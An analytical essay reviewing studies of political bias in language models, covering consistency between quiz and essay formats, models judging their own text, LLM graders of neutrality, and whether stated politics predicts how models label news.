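Tuning lowers Gemma's consistency by 11 points when neutral answers are counted, but not when they are excluded. The tuned model switches between taking a side and declining to take one, but it contradicts itself about as often as the base model does. The drop is therefore not evidence that tuning makes a model's political positions less consistent. After tuning, Qwen looks slightly worse when neutral answers are counted and clearly better when they are excluded.

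Larger models were not reliably steadier. DeepSeek's agreement rose from 22.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 46.5% at 14 billion, and Llama's rose from 37.4% at 1 billion to 62.0% at 8 billion. But Gemma's peaked at 64.2% at 4 billion and fell to 49.9% at 12 billion, and Qwen's peaked at 70.8% at 7 billion and fell to 54.5% at 14 billion. The format comparison used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, so its main figure might have been different with the steadier 4-billion-parameter version.

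### Why the two verdicts differ

Moore and colleagues call models relatively consistent, while Osman and colleagues report limited consistency, partly because they score consistency differently. If every match scores 0 and every mismatch scores .46 on the scale that Moore and colleagues use, Gemma's mismatch rate of 40.2% becomes an average of about .19. Llama 3 has the same average across related questions, which is well below the human average and contributed to Moore and colleagues' favourable conclusion. The two figures measure different kinds of consistency, but the conversion shows that a model can be "relatively consistent" on this scale and still contradict itself often.

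The questions also differ in how clear they are. "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" contains one claim, and a reader knows what "yes" means. A politician's post may contain several claims, a joke and a reference to recent news, and machine translation can make it less clear. A model can give conflicting answers about such a post because it has interpreted the post in two ways. Some posts may also not have been controversial, since about one in seven of those flagged by the selection classifier in a test were not.

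The studies also differed in their answer options. Moore and colleagues mostly allowed only support and opposition, so their judge had to assign each paragraph one of those two labels. With only two labels, some matches will happen by chance, and a lukewarm paragraph can easily get the same label as the choice. Osman and colleagues had four labels, so a shift from mild support to neutrality counted as a mismatch.

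Model size has the least support of the possible explanations, though it is the most obvious one. The models in the first study had at least 34 billion parameters, and Gemma has 12 billion. Size made little consistent difference in WorldPOLL, but none of the models in its size comparison exceeded 14 billion, so a benefit could still appear in larger models. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna don't suggest that newer commercial models solve the problem. On 100 posts from Russia's ruling bloc, it had a stable supportive stance on 4 and a stable opposing stance on 17. It did better on posts from the Russian opposition, with a stable supportive stance on 42 and a stable opposing stance on 2, but it still had neither on more than half of them.

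Applying the WorldPOLL procedure to the yes-or-no questions, with the same options in both formats, would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, the 59.8% is best read as a result for one mid-sized model on messy material, with a neutral option in only one of the two formats.

### Agreement on the overall leaning

A model can give conflicting answers to many individual questions and still lean the same way overall. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) tested GPT-4 with a Pew Research Center questionnaire and with essays on the same themes. GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 200 times in the role of an average American. Its answers tracked those of left-wing Americans more closely than the actual public's average answers did. Across 19 questions, the slope of the relationship with left-wing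 Americans' answers was 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for the actual public.

For the essays, GPT-4 wrote 20 paragraphs on each theme from a "general perspective", 20 from a left-wing one and 20 from a right-wing one. A separate language model then scored how similar in meaning the general paragraphs were to the other two sets. The general paragraphs were closer to the left-wing set on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing set on 4, including American military supremacy, and tied on 2.

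GPT-4 appears left-leaning in both formats, but the comparisons differ. The questionnaire compares GPT-4 with real people, while the essay test compares it with its own imitation of the left and the right. If GPT-4 writes a caricature of right-wing opinion, a moderate essay will look left-wing next to it. The roles GPT-4 is given also differ, since an average American is a particular kind of person, unlike a "general perspective". The result supports the view that both formats lean the same way, but it can't show whether GPT-4's essay on a topic such as offensive speech matched its answer to the question about it.

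Röttger and colleagues studied only free text, but on a scale that helps to interpret the other results. They took writing requests from real chat logs and replaced the topic with a blank, which gave 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". They filled the blanks with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively. Their experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five texts per request from eight models.

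With neutral wording, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. It leaned for or against on 111 of these and was mostly neutral on the other 69, including the ethics of abortion. So stances in free text are consistent enough to measure. But if a quiz forced GPT-4o-mini to answer yes or no on those 69 issues, either answer would differ from the neutral stance it usually takes in writing.

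"At least half" also leaves room for a lot of variation. A model could support an issue in 60% of its texts and always pick "support" in a quiz. A researcher who collected one text per issue would then record a mismatch 40% of the time, even though the model's typical text agrees with its choice. Moore and colleagues and Osman and colleagues both collected one text per prompt, so their comparisons can't show whether a model's usual stance changes with the format or its writing simply varies.

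On 17 of 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had American voters' answers, the models' texts were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. Most of the models in WorldPOLL likewise favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans. An overall leaning is an average over many questions, so contradictions on single questions can cancel out. A quiz may therefore predict the general slant of a model's essays much better than the stance of any single essay.

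### How much wording alone can do

Stances also change when the format stays the same, so a fair estimate of the format's effect has to allow for that. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes. A judge model labelled every answer, and people who checked 60 of the labels agreed with 58. Some prompts reversed the question, some added an argument against the model's first stance, some gave arguments for both sides, and some were in a local language.

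The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Reversing the question changed the stance in 27 of the 216 cases (12.5%), and an opposing argument changed it in 45 (about 21%). Language mattered at least as much. When a dispute involved two countries with different languages, the stance reversed between those languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece on the Aegean islands in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish.

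The 12.5% roughly indicates how often rewording alone changes the recorded stance on a fairly clear issue. Gemma's mismatch between formats is much higher, at 40%, which is some evidence that format has an effect beyond that of wording. The comparison is loose because the models, issues and labels all differ. Some of the reversals also weren't true opposites. In one pair, the questions are whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can answer "yes" to both without contradiction.

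Writing requests that seem neutral can also carry a stance. Chalkidis compared templates in the style of *IssueBench* with requests that Claude Opus 4.8 had written to resemble real users' messages. He gave both kinds to GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 and scored the answers from −2 to +2, with opposite sides of an issue at the two ends. For GPT-5.4 mini, the scores for neutral requests differed between the two kinds by 0.42 points on average. Answers to the templated requests scored further from the middle in 14 of 18 comparisons.

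Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of that difference. On climate change, where negative scores favour urgent action, GPT-5.4 mini's answers to requests for information scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with the more natural requests. The template's topic was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which apparently led the model to write as if a response was needed. Another template referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which sounds like a criticism of Russia. A researcher who compared templated essays with a neutrally worded quiz could easily mistake the effect of such a phrase for an effect of the format.

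The kind of text requested also matters. Chalkidis also gave GPT-5.4 mini natural-sounding requests that leaned towards the less urgent side of the climate debate. When asked for a piece of writing, the model went along with the user and scored +1.00. When asked for its opinion, it scored −0.14, slightly on the other side. An essay written to order mostly shows that the model follows instructions, so a fixed-choice answer that contradicts it is weak evidence of inconsistency. Comparisons between the two formats should use opinion requests, because they are closer to fixed-choice questions.

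## Models that judge political text they wrote themselves

An essay written on request reveals little about a model's own stance. Making the model write an essay for each side and then pick the one it prefers may reveal more. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) tested seven openly available models this way in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each.

On each of 1,000 topics relevant to American elections, a model wrote a Democratic article, a Republican article and an article with no side specified, which counted as neutral. The same model later read the two partisan articles, or all three, and answered "Which article do you prefer?" with a number. The researchers shuffled the articles and did not tell the model who had written them or why. Because the model wrote every article, a preference for its own style couldn't affect the choice.

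| Model | Two articles: Democratic / Republican (%) | Three articles: Democratic / Republican / neutral (%) | Democratic share of the partisan choices among three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 / 24 | 44 / 17 / 39 | 72 |
| GLM | 74 / 26 | 48 / 15 / 37 | 76 |
| Gemma | 67 / 33 | 49 / 12 / 39 | 80 |
| Qwen | 59 / 41 | 45 / 21 / 34 | 68 |
| Mistral | 59 / 41 | 50 / 22 / 28 | 69 |
| Llama | 54 / 46 | 49 / 17 / 34 | 74 |
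| Command R7B | 52 / 48 | 35 / 33 / 32 | 51 |

All seven models chose the Democratic article more often than the Republican one, although Command R7B's 52% is within the margin of error of an even split. With only those two articles to choose from, Llama was nearly balanced, choosing the Democratic one 54% of the time and the Republican one 46%. When a neutral article was added, those shares fell to 49% and 17%. By the last column, Llama leans further towards the Democrats than Phi-4 does, so ranking these models by bias depends on how many articles they could choose from.

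If a model tends to pick the first article, shuffling the order stops that habit from favouring either party, but it also makes the model look balanced. A model that always answered "1" would score about 50–50 with two articles and split its choices evenly among three, which is close to what Command R7B did. Kennedy and colleagues call it one of the least biased models. They also credit it with integrity because its preference percentages matched those it gave when asked which article was less biased, but always answering "1" would also produce matching percentages. Showing the model each pair in both orders, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did with their judge, would have exposed the habit.

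The researchers repeated the test on 1,048 economic headlines, using socialist and capitalist articles. Qwen chose the socialist article 67% of the time and GLM 59%, while the other five models were within five points of an even split. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this reflects the two models' Chinese origin. The regional pattern was weaker when the models could also choose a neutral article. Qwen chose the socialist article 35% of the time and the capitalist one 27%, and the French model Mistral had almost the same ratio, choosing them 41% and 32% of the time.

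### The judge's politics or the writer's skill

These percentages measure the models' preference when they judge text. They don't show that the models favour Democrats when they write freely, because Kennedy and colleagues chose which side each partisan article took.

They don't even show that the judge favored the Democratic position, because the models may have written cruder articles for the Republican side, as GPT-4 may have done with the right-wing essays in Motoki and colleagues' study. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that articles from one perspective might merely appear less biased, but they don't settle whether this happened.

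Ten human annotators labelled 500 of the articles as socialist, neutral or capitalist, with giveaway words such as "capitalism" blanked out. The majority label matched the assigned slant 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The rate ranged from 63% for Gemma's articles to 87% for Phi-4's. So the models could usually write with a given slant, at least on economics. But the annotators did not label any of the Democratic and Republican articles or say which articles were better written.

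Another experiment hints that the articles affect the result. Kennedy and colleagues moved the assigned side from the user's request into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model sees before the user's message. The system prompt now told the model that it was, for example, "a Republican journalist", and the user simply asked for an article. The judge and the question stayed the same, but most models' political preferences became weaker, especially those of Phi-4 and GLM. The Republican articles may have improved, or both articles may have become less partisan, which would give a partisan judge less to react to.

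Having the models judge each other's articles would be a better test. If Phi-4 also chose the Democratic article 76% of the time when Llama had written both, the lean would probably come from Phi-4's judging. If Llama started to strongly favour the Democratic article when it judged Phi-4's pairs, the lean would more likely come from the writing.

### Describing a person, then rating the description

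Researchers can avoid assigning a side by asking for something that doesn't sound political. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) began with requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then started a new conversation with the same model, presented its description as something that "someone wrote", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five options, from "very negative" to "very positive".

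This second step labels text rather than judging it. Buyl and colleagues ran the procedure on 19 models and 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages, leaving out any that a model didn't support. They tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

The ratings differed by language and by the model's region of origin. The largest pattern was a spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models prompted in English, French or Spanish were nearer the progressive end. American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese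 leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini rated figures with progressive values higher than xAI's Grok did, and Grok gave higher ratings to advocates of national sovereignty.

The descriptions are closer to ordinary use than essays written to order. However, each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come from the writing or the rating. Two models might write the same paragraph about Snowden, and one might rate it neutral and the other positive. Self-rating could also hide a model's slant. A model that treats admiration for Snowden as plain fact may write a favorable description and then label it "neutral".

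When Buyl and colleagues compare languages and regions, they subtract each group's average rating. This corrects for a group of models that rates everyone generously, but not for one that rates descriptions of particular kinds of people as more positive than they are. Giving all the descriptions to the same rater would separate the writing from the rating, although that rater's own slant would then affect every score.

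### When poor judgment looks like an opinion

A model may also be worse at reading a text than at writing one. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do so. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing an answer and at picking the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models was better than people at writing but worse at picking.

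The gap widened when the wrong options were harder to spot. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of an article 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes when asked about its own writing. It wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

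Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, found a similar problem with 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly but was right only 80% of the time when it graded other models' answers. It also failed to approve about 7.7% of its own correct answers, and GPT-3.5 failed to approve 18% of its own.

Google's PaLM-2 failed to approve only about 4% of its own correct answers, but it also approved 262 of 313 wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. It was a more lenient grader rather than a better one, much like the model that answers "yes" to everything in a test of generator-validator consistency.

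These models are about three years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The difference between writing and judging still matters for political tests, because a lack of skill can look like a difference of opinion.

Random errors alone can't cause this. If the researchers shuffle the articles, a judge that can't tell good ones from bad ones will pick each side about half the time, and so will look balanced.

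A shortcut can make a judge look partisan. Suppose a judge always picks the longer article, and the model that wrote the articles happened to make the one for the Democrats longer on 76% of the topics. This judge would get exactly Phi-4's score without considering politics. Length is a plausible shortcut, since the people in West and colleagues' study often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones partly because they were longer. Models are most likely to use shortcuts when the options are hard to tell apart, as two competent articles by the same model on the same topic often are.

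Kennedy and colleagues' results rule out an inability to recognise slant as the reason the models often preferred slanted articles. Given the annotators' guidelines and asked to find the neutral article among three on economics, the models succeeded 68% to 85% of the time. When asked which article they preferred, they chose the neutral one only 27% to 40% of the time.

Researchers could test whether a judge relies on a shortcut such as length by giving it pairs of articles on non-political topics. A judge that picks the longer of two articles about gardening probably isn't expressing a political view when it does the same with articles about taxes. Researchers could also trim the political articles to equal length and see whether the judge still prefers the same ones.

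### Models as graders of political neutrality

AI companies now use language models to grade how politically neutral their products are. The companies have commercial and political reasons to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic promoted Claude's neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Any political slant in the grader could affect the published score.

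#### Three judges that agree

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to deal with this by using three judges. They put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios about matters such as a union drive or a surveillance camera scheme, with growing pressure to take a side. The responses were then scored by Grok 4.1, which had been the furthest right in earlier trials, GPT-4.1 mini, which had been the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been relatively centrist. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also among the eight models tested.

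On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the judges gave a clearly left-leaning control text an average of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. But there was only one control text of each kind, and the judges agreed in placing the balanced one left of centre.

The scoring formula may be responsible for that. Judges rate each text from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five that count as left-wing and five that count as right-wing. The formula subtracts 10 from each rating, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up. "Nuanced pragmatism" has a weight of +0.875, so it counts as left-wing, and "moral certainty" has a weight of −1, so it counts as right-wing. Suppose a balanced text gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and 10 for everything else. Its total is

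0.875 × (18 − 10) + (−1) × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = 13,

which is most of the way to 15.5. Under this formula, a text can score as left-wing just by being careful.

The same two traits account for 43% of Grok's score of −17.8 in the table of trait ratings, mainly because Grok sounded confident. If the centre is set at the balanced text's score instead of at zero, the eight models lean left by an average of only about 2 points in that table and about 10 points in another table in the same paper. Close agreement between the three judges doesn't rule out this kind of error, because they all apply the same definitions.

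#### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Among older models, o3 scored as high as 0.138 and GPT-4o as high as 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models.

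GPT-5 thinking was therefore grading itself and its predecessors. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had created to illustrate its own rules on objectivity. This can show whether the grader applies OpenAI's standard, but not whether people of different political views would accept that standard. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with people or with another company's model. Even the reference answers did not score zero, so, as with the balanced text in PoliticsBench, the grader does not place neutral text at the neutral point of the scale.

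OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. This estimate depends on the same grader, and the total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude. If the share were similar for ChatGPT's responses, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low.

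#### Anthropic's even-handedness scores

Anthropic checked its grader more thoroughly in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, such as one essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well, with similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader ranked itself fourth of six, so it did not obviously favour itself.

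On a smaller sample, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades on 92% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet's on 94%. In a similar test, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that its results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader. But the six scores average about 90%, and if both graders passed 90% of pairs, 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.56.

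Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a pattern in the disagreements, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer addressed the request and the other only said the issue was complex. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, which had the worst score, so this difference in standards affected it most. This looks more like a disagreement about what counts as equal help than a difference in politics, but it can still change a model's score.

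Later Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports that Anthropic's October figure for the Claude 5.5 models was 99%. It also reports finding no published number of pairs, margin of error or named grader for that result. These gaps matter because the two graders in 2025 disagreed on 8% of pairs, more than the rise from 94% to 99%.

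The site also ran its own test of two Claude models, with 36 mirrored pairs and a judge from another company. The judge passed the models on 34 to 36 of the pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, so the test suggests the models are fairly even-handed but can't confirm a score of 99%.

#### People as graders

Human raters provide a check that doesn't rely on another language model. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. This is compatible with Anthropic's scores, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

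## Whether stated politics predicts how a model labels other people's texts

Someone who wants to sort news articles by political slant might pick a model that scores as centrist on a political quiz, hoping that its labels will be neutral too. This only works if a model's answers about its own politics predict its errors in labelling other people's writing. Ideally they wouldn't, because a label should depend on the text and not on the labeller's opinions. Few researchers have measured both the answers and the errors in the same models.

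### Twenty-six models rate the news

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, SapplyValues and 8Values. Each model took each questionnaire ten times. The same models then rated 1,063 articles from Ground News, a site that gathers coverage from many outlets, on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right).

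Across 27,638 ratings, the models placed articles an average of 0.26 points further left than Ground News's own labels did. The average shift was leftward for 24 of the 26 models and ranged from −1.06 for Phi-3.5 to +0.09 for GPT-5 nano.

| Ground News label | Ratings | Exact matches | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 78 | 19% | 1.31 |
| Left | 1,425 | 42% | 1.01 |
| Lean left | 8,084 | 31% | 0.88 |
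| Centre | 9,182 | 48% | 0.69 |
| Lean right | 4,546 | 20% | 1.11 |
| Right | 3,389 | 26% | 1.61 |
| Far right | 728 | 2% | 1.88 |

Sakhawat and colleagues emphasise that the models recognised far-left articles much better than far-right ones, but the study had only 3 far-left articles (78 ratings from 26 models), compared with 28 far-right ones. The percentages correspond to 15 exactly matching ratings in each category.

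The models also did better on the left in the larger categories, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on those 3 articles. But a general leftward shift in the ratings would produce the same asymmetry, so it isn't separate evidence of bias. Part of that shift could come from caution. The Ground News labels average about +0.09, slightly right of centre, so a model that rated every article 0 would appear to shift the news 0.09 points to the left.

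To find out whether a model's politics predicted its errors, the researchers ran three regressions:

- They compared each model's progressivism score with the gap between its errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066).
- They compared its scores for economic equality and social progress with its shift on centre articles (p = 0.244 and p = 0.790).
- They compared its economic score on the Political Compass with its errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855).

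The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, and none of these results meets that standard. The abstract reports no evidence of a link, but an appendix goes further and treats the results as support for the hypothesis that a model's stated politics and its labelling are unrelated.

### Why the result doesn't show independence

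Twenty-six models are too few to reliably detect anything but a strong correlation. The true correlation would have to be about 0.53 for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three.

None of the regressions tests the simplest link, between a model's economic score and its average shift across all articles. The paper reports both figures for every model, and their correlation is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.41. The correlation stays close to zero without Phi-3.5, the outlier. A strong link is therefore unlikely among these models, but a moderate one in either direction is still possible.

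These models also barely differ in their politics. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 fall in the libertarian-left quadrant, and Command R falls just inside the authoritarian-left quadrant. Their economic scores have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

A narrow range like this weakens any correlation. If ρ is the correlation across a wide range of models, and u is the narrow group's standard deviation divided by the wide group's, the correlation within the narrow group is roughly

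r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

Suppose that models spread across the whole spectrum had a standard deviation of 3.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between politics and labelling. Then u = 0.4, and the correlation among the 26 models would be only about 0.22, probably too small for this study to detect. The paper includes one model with a clearly right-of-centre economic score, Grok 4.1 Fast at +3.0, but it was used only in a separate test of question wording and rated no articles.

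The Ground News labels are also a problem because they describe outlets, not individual articles. A plain report of a court ruling is labeled "right" if a right-wing outlet published it, so a model that correctly rates it 0 appears to make an error. This affects two of the regressions, because they use the size of each model's errors. It hardly affects the correlation of 0.02, since the models rated nearly the same articles and a misplaced label shifts all their averages equally.

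The regression with p = 0.066 also deserves attention. Its coefficient of −0.153 implies that the gap between far-right and far-left errors should be about 1 point smaller for the most progressive model than for the least progressive one, which is a large effect given that the average gap is about 0.6. This conflicts with the idea that progressive models are bad at recognising the far right. But the gap depends on how each model rated just 3 far-left articles. The effect could also reflect ability, since proprietary models scored higher on progressivism than open ones (4.5 against 2.6) and may be better at reading comprehension.

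Researchers can get a wider range of political stances from models by assigning them in the prompt. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 27B without a role gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic questions on the Political Compass. In the role of a right-wing libertarian, it gave right-leaning answers to 85% of them. The researchers then gave models political roles and had them decide whether each of 13,320 texts was hate speech against a particular group. The roles affected the labels only modestly compared with the model's size and the targeted group.

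This is better evidence of a weak link than the 26-model result, because the stated politics did vary. However, playing a right-winger in a questionnaire may not carry over to a task with no obvious right-wing answer, and an assigned role isn't the model's usual stance.

### Stable scores from unstable answers

An unreliable questionnaire could also hide a link, but these scores were stable. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models the questionnaires with ten different introductions. On the five axes they highlight, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, and the wording accounted for less than 2%. The authority axis of SapplyValues was less stable, at 73%.

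This could still be consistent with the many changes of stance that Alali and colleagues and others recorded, because a questionnaire score is an average, in which random changes in single answers mostly cancel out.

Suppose three models each answer 60 questions, and their chances of choosing the left-wing answer to any question are 50%, 70% and 90%. From one run to the next, they would change 50%, 42% and 18% of their answers, but their total scores would vary little, with a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 percentage points. Differences between the models would account for about 90% of the variance in scores.

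The ten introductions were also near-synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". The answer format never changed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* varied much more, and changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass.

A stable score can still mislead if it is named after the wrong trait. Sakhawat and colleagues tested models on the social axis of the Political Compass, which is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian. Scores on it had almost no correlation with the authority axis of SapplyValues (0.03), but correlated at 0.72 with cultural progressivism. The economic axes of the three questionnaires had correlations above 0.9 with each other.

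An average also leaves out the model's stance on the issue in the article, which is what it would most likely draw on when labelling. The largest models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* leaned libertarian left overall, but about three in ten of their answers pointed away from that position. If such a model opposed abortion and supported higher taxes, its opinions might distort its labels on the two topics in opposite directions, and its total score would predict neither distortion. A better test would compare a model's stance on abortion with its labels for articles about abortion. That comparison only works on issues where models disagree, and Alali and colleagues found that all nine of their models took the same side on 8 of 24 issues.

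### Changing only the name

Experiments that change one detail of a text don't need a correct label. If the model's label changes, the changed detail must have caused it.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each statement appeared once without a party name and once with the name of each of four parties, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

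Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the centre-left Social Democrats' name made one 6.7 points more likely. The far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The centre-right People's Party's name also made a "negative" label more likely, but the effect was small and was not significant in every analysis.

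These names affected human coders less. In Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's original 2018 experiment, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had a significant effect. The Greens' name made people 22 points more likely to choose "positive", compared with 45.6 points for the models in a similar analysis.

The 45.6 and 13.9 figures come from the same labels. The 45.6 is for a typical statement, whose chance of a "positive" label rises from about 14% to about 60%. The 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including clear-cut ones whose labels a party name could hardly affect.

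Vallejo Vera and Driggers didn't measure the models' own views on immigration, and their results can be explained without assuming the models have any. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, so the party's name is good evidence of what the author meant. Left-wing and right-wing readers would both expect the Freedom Party to want less immigration. Using the name is a mistake only if the label should describe the words alone.

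Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, used sentences that leave less room for this defence. One reads "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", and the model must label the sentiment towards X as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, chosen so that a new name would not make them false or ungrammatical. They tested seven models in six languages and collected nearly 25 million labels.

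The entropy of a sentence's labels is zero if every politician's name gets the same label, and it grows as the labels spread out. The average entropy across sentences was above zero in all 42 combinations of model and language. Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians tended to get more positive labels, and right-wing and far-right politicians more negative ones. The bias was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

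Larger models were more accurate but also more biased, so the bias isn't limited to less accurate models. For instance, Llama 3 70B showed a significant bias against far-right politicians in Arabic, while Llama 3 8B did not.

When the researchers replaced the politicians with invented people of the same sex, age and country, most of the political pattern disappeared. The models were therefore responding to what they had learned about the real politicians. The remaining effect was small, with female names averaging +0.03 and male names −0.01 on a scale from −1 to +1.

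Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that the seven models have a left-libertarian bias, partly because the pattern matches earlier questionnaire results, but they didn't ask these models for their own views. A model could learn from critical news coverage to associate a far-right politician's name with negative words, and then mislabel sentences about that politician however it answers a political questionnaire.

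### Which way an error points

Researchers have also tried to infer a model's politics from its labelling errors. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, asked GPT-3.5 to label news articles as left, right, centre or uncertain. One of their two collections has 1,022 sets of three articles, and each set has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing account of the same event.

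GPT-3.5 called 60.5% of the left-wing articles in that collection "centre", and it made this mistake less often with right-wing articles. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign of left-leaning views, reasoning that a left-wing reader finds left-wing articles normal. This assumes that the errors came from political bias and not from an inability to judge articles, which is a big assumption because the model's F1 score on the task was only 26%.

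The researchers had GPT-3.5 continue articles from their opening words, but did not give it a questionnaire. After openings of 20 to 80 tokens, its continuations resembled the left-wing articles more often than the right-wing ones. After 320 tokens, they resembled the right-wing articles more often. The researchers suggest that a longer opening reveals more of a right-wing article's slant because those articles are shorter. GPT-3.5 labelled about 70% of its own continuations "centre", while the researchers' other methods classified only about 15% that way.

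In the December 2025 study *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT labelled articles on five topics as left, centre or right. Gemini was the worst at recognising left-wing articles and the best at recognising right-wing ones. The researchers inferred that it was closer to the right, whereas Lin and colleagues, who found a similar pattern, would have called it left-leaning.

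Both interpretations are plausible. A left-wing reader may mistake left-wing articles for neutral ones, or may know left-wing language well enough to spot it easily. A model's errors don't show which is happening unless we also measure its views separately. The 26 models in the Ground News study placed articles too far left, which would suggest right-wing views by Lin and colleagues' reasoning, yet all of them leaned left on economics.

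The direction of the errors also changed with the topic. This table gives the approximate share of each model's errors that placed articles too far to the right. The rest placed them too far to the left, and asterisks mark shares that differ significantly from an even split.

| Topic of the articles | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 62%* | 60%* | 58%* | 74%* |
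| Race and racism | 24%* | 26%* | 20%* | 46% |
| Immigration | 52% | 53% | 44%* | 62%* |
| LGBT | 41% | 45% | 40%* | 64%* |
| Abortion | 45% | 47% | 44% | 60% |

A single figure for Gemini would make it look more balanced than it is, because its rightward errors on elections would offset its leftward errors on race.

The mix of left-wing and right-wing articles may explain some of the change between topics. A model can only mislabel a left-wing article by moving it to the right. If it labelled 300 left-wing and 100 right-wing articles "centre", 75% of its errors would move articles to the right, even if it had no political preference. But the mix can't explain why GPT and Gemini differ so much on race, because they labelled the same articles.

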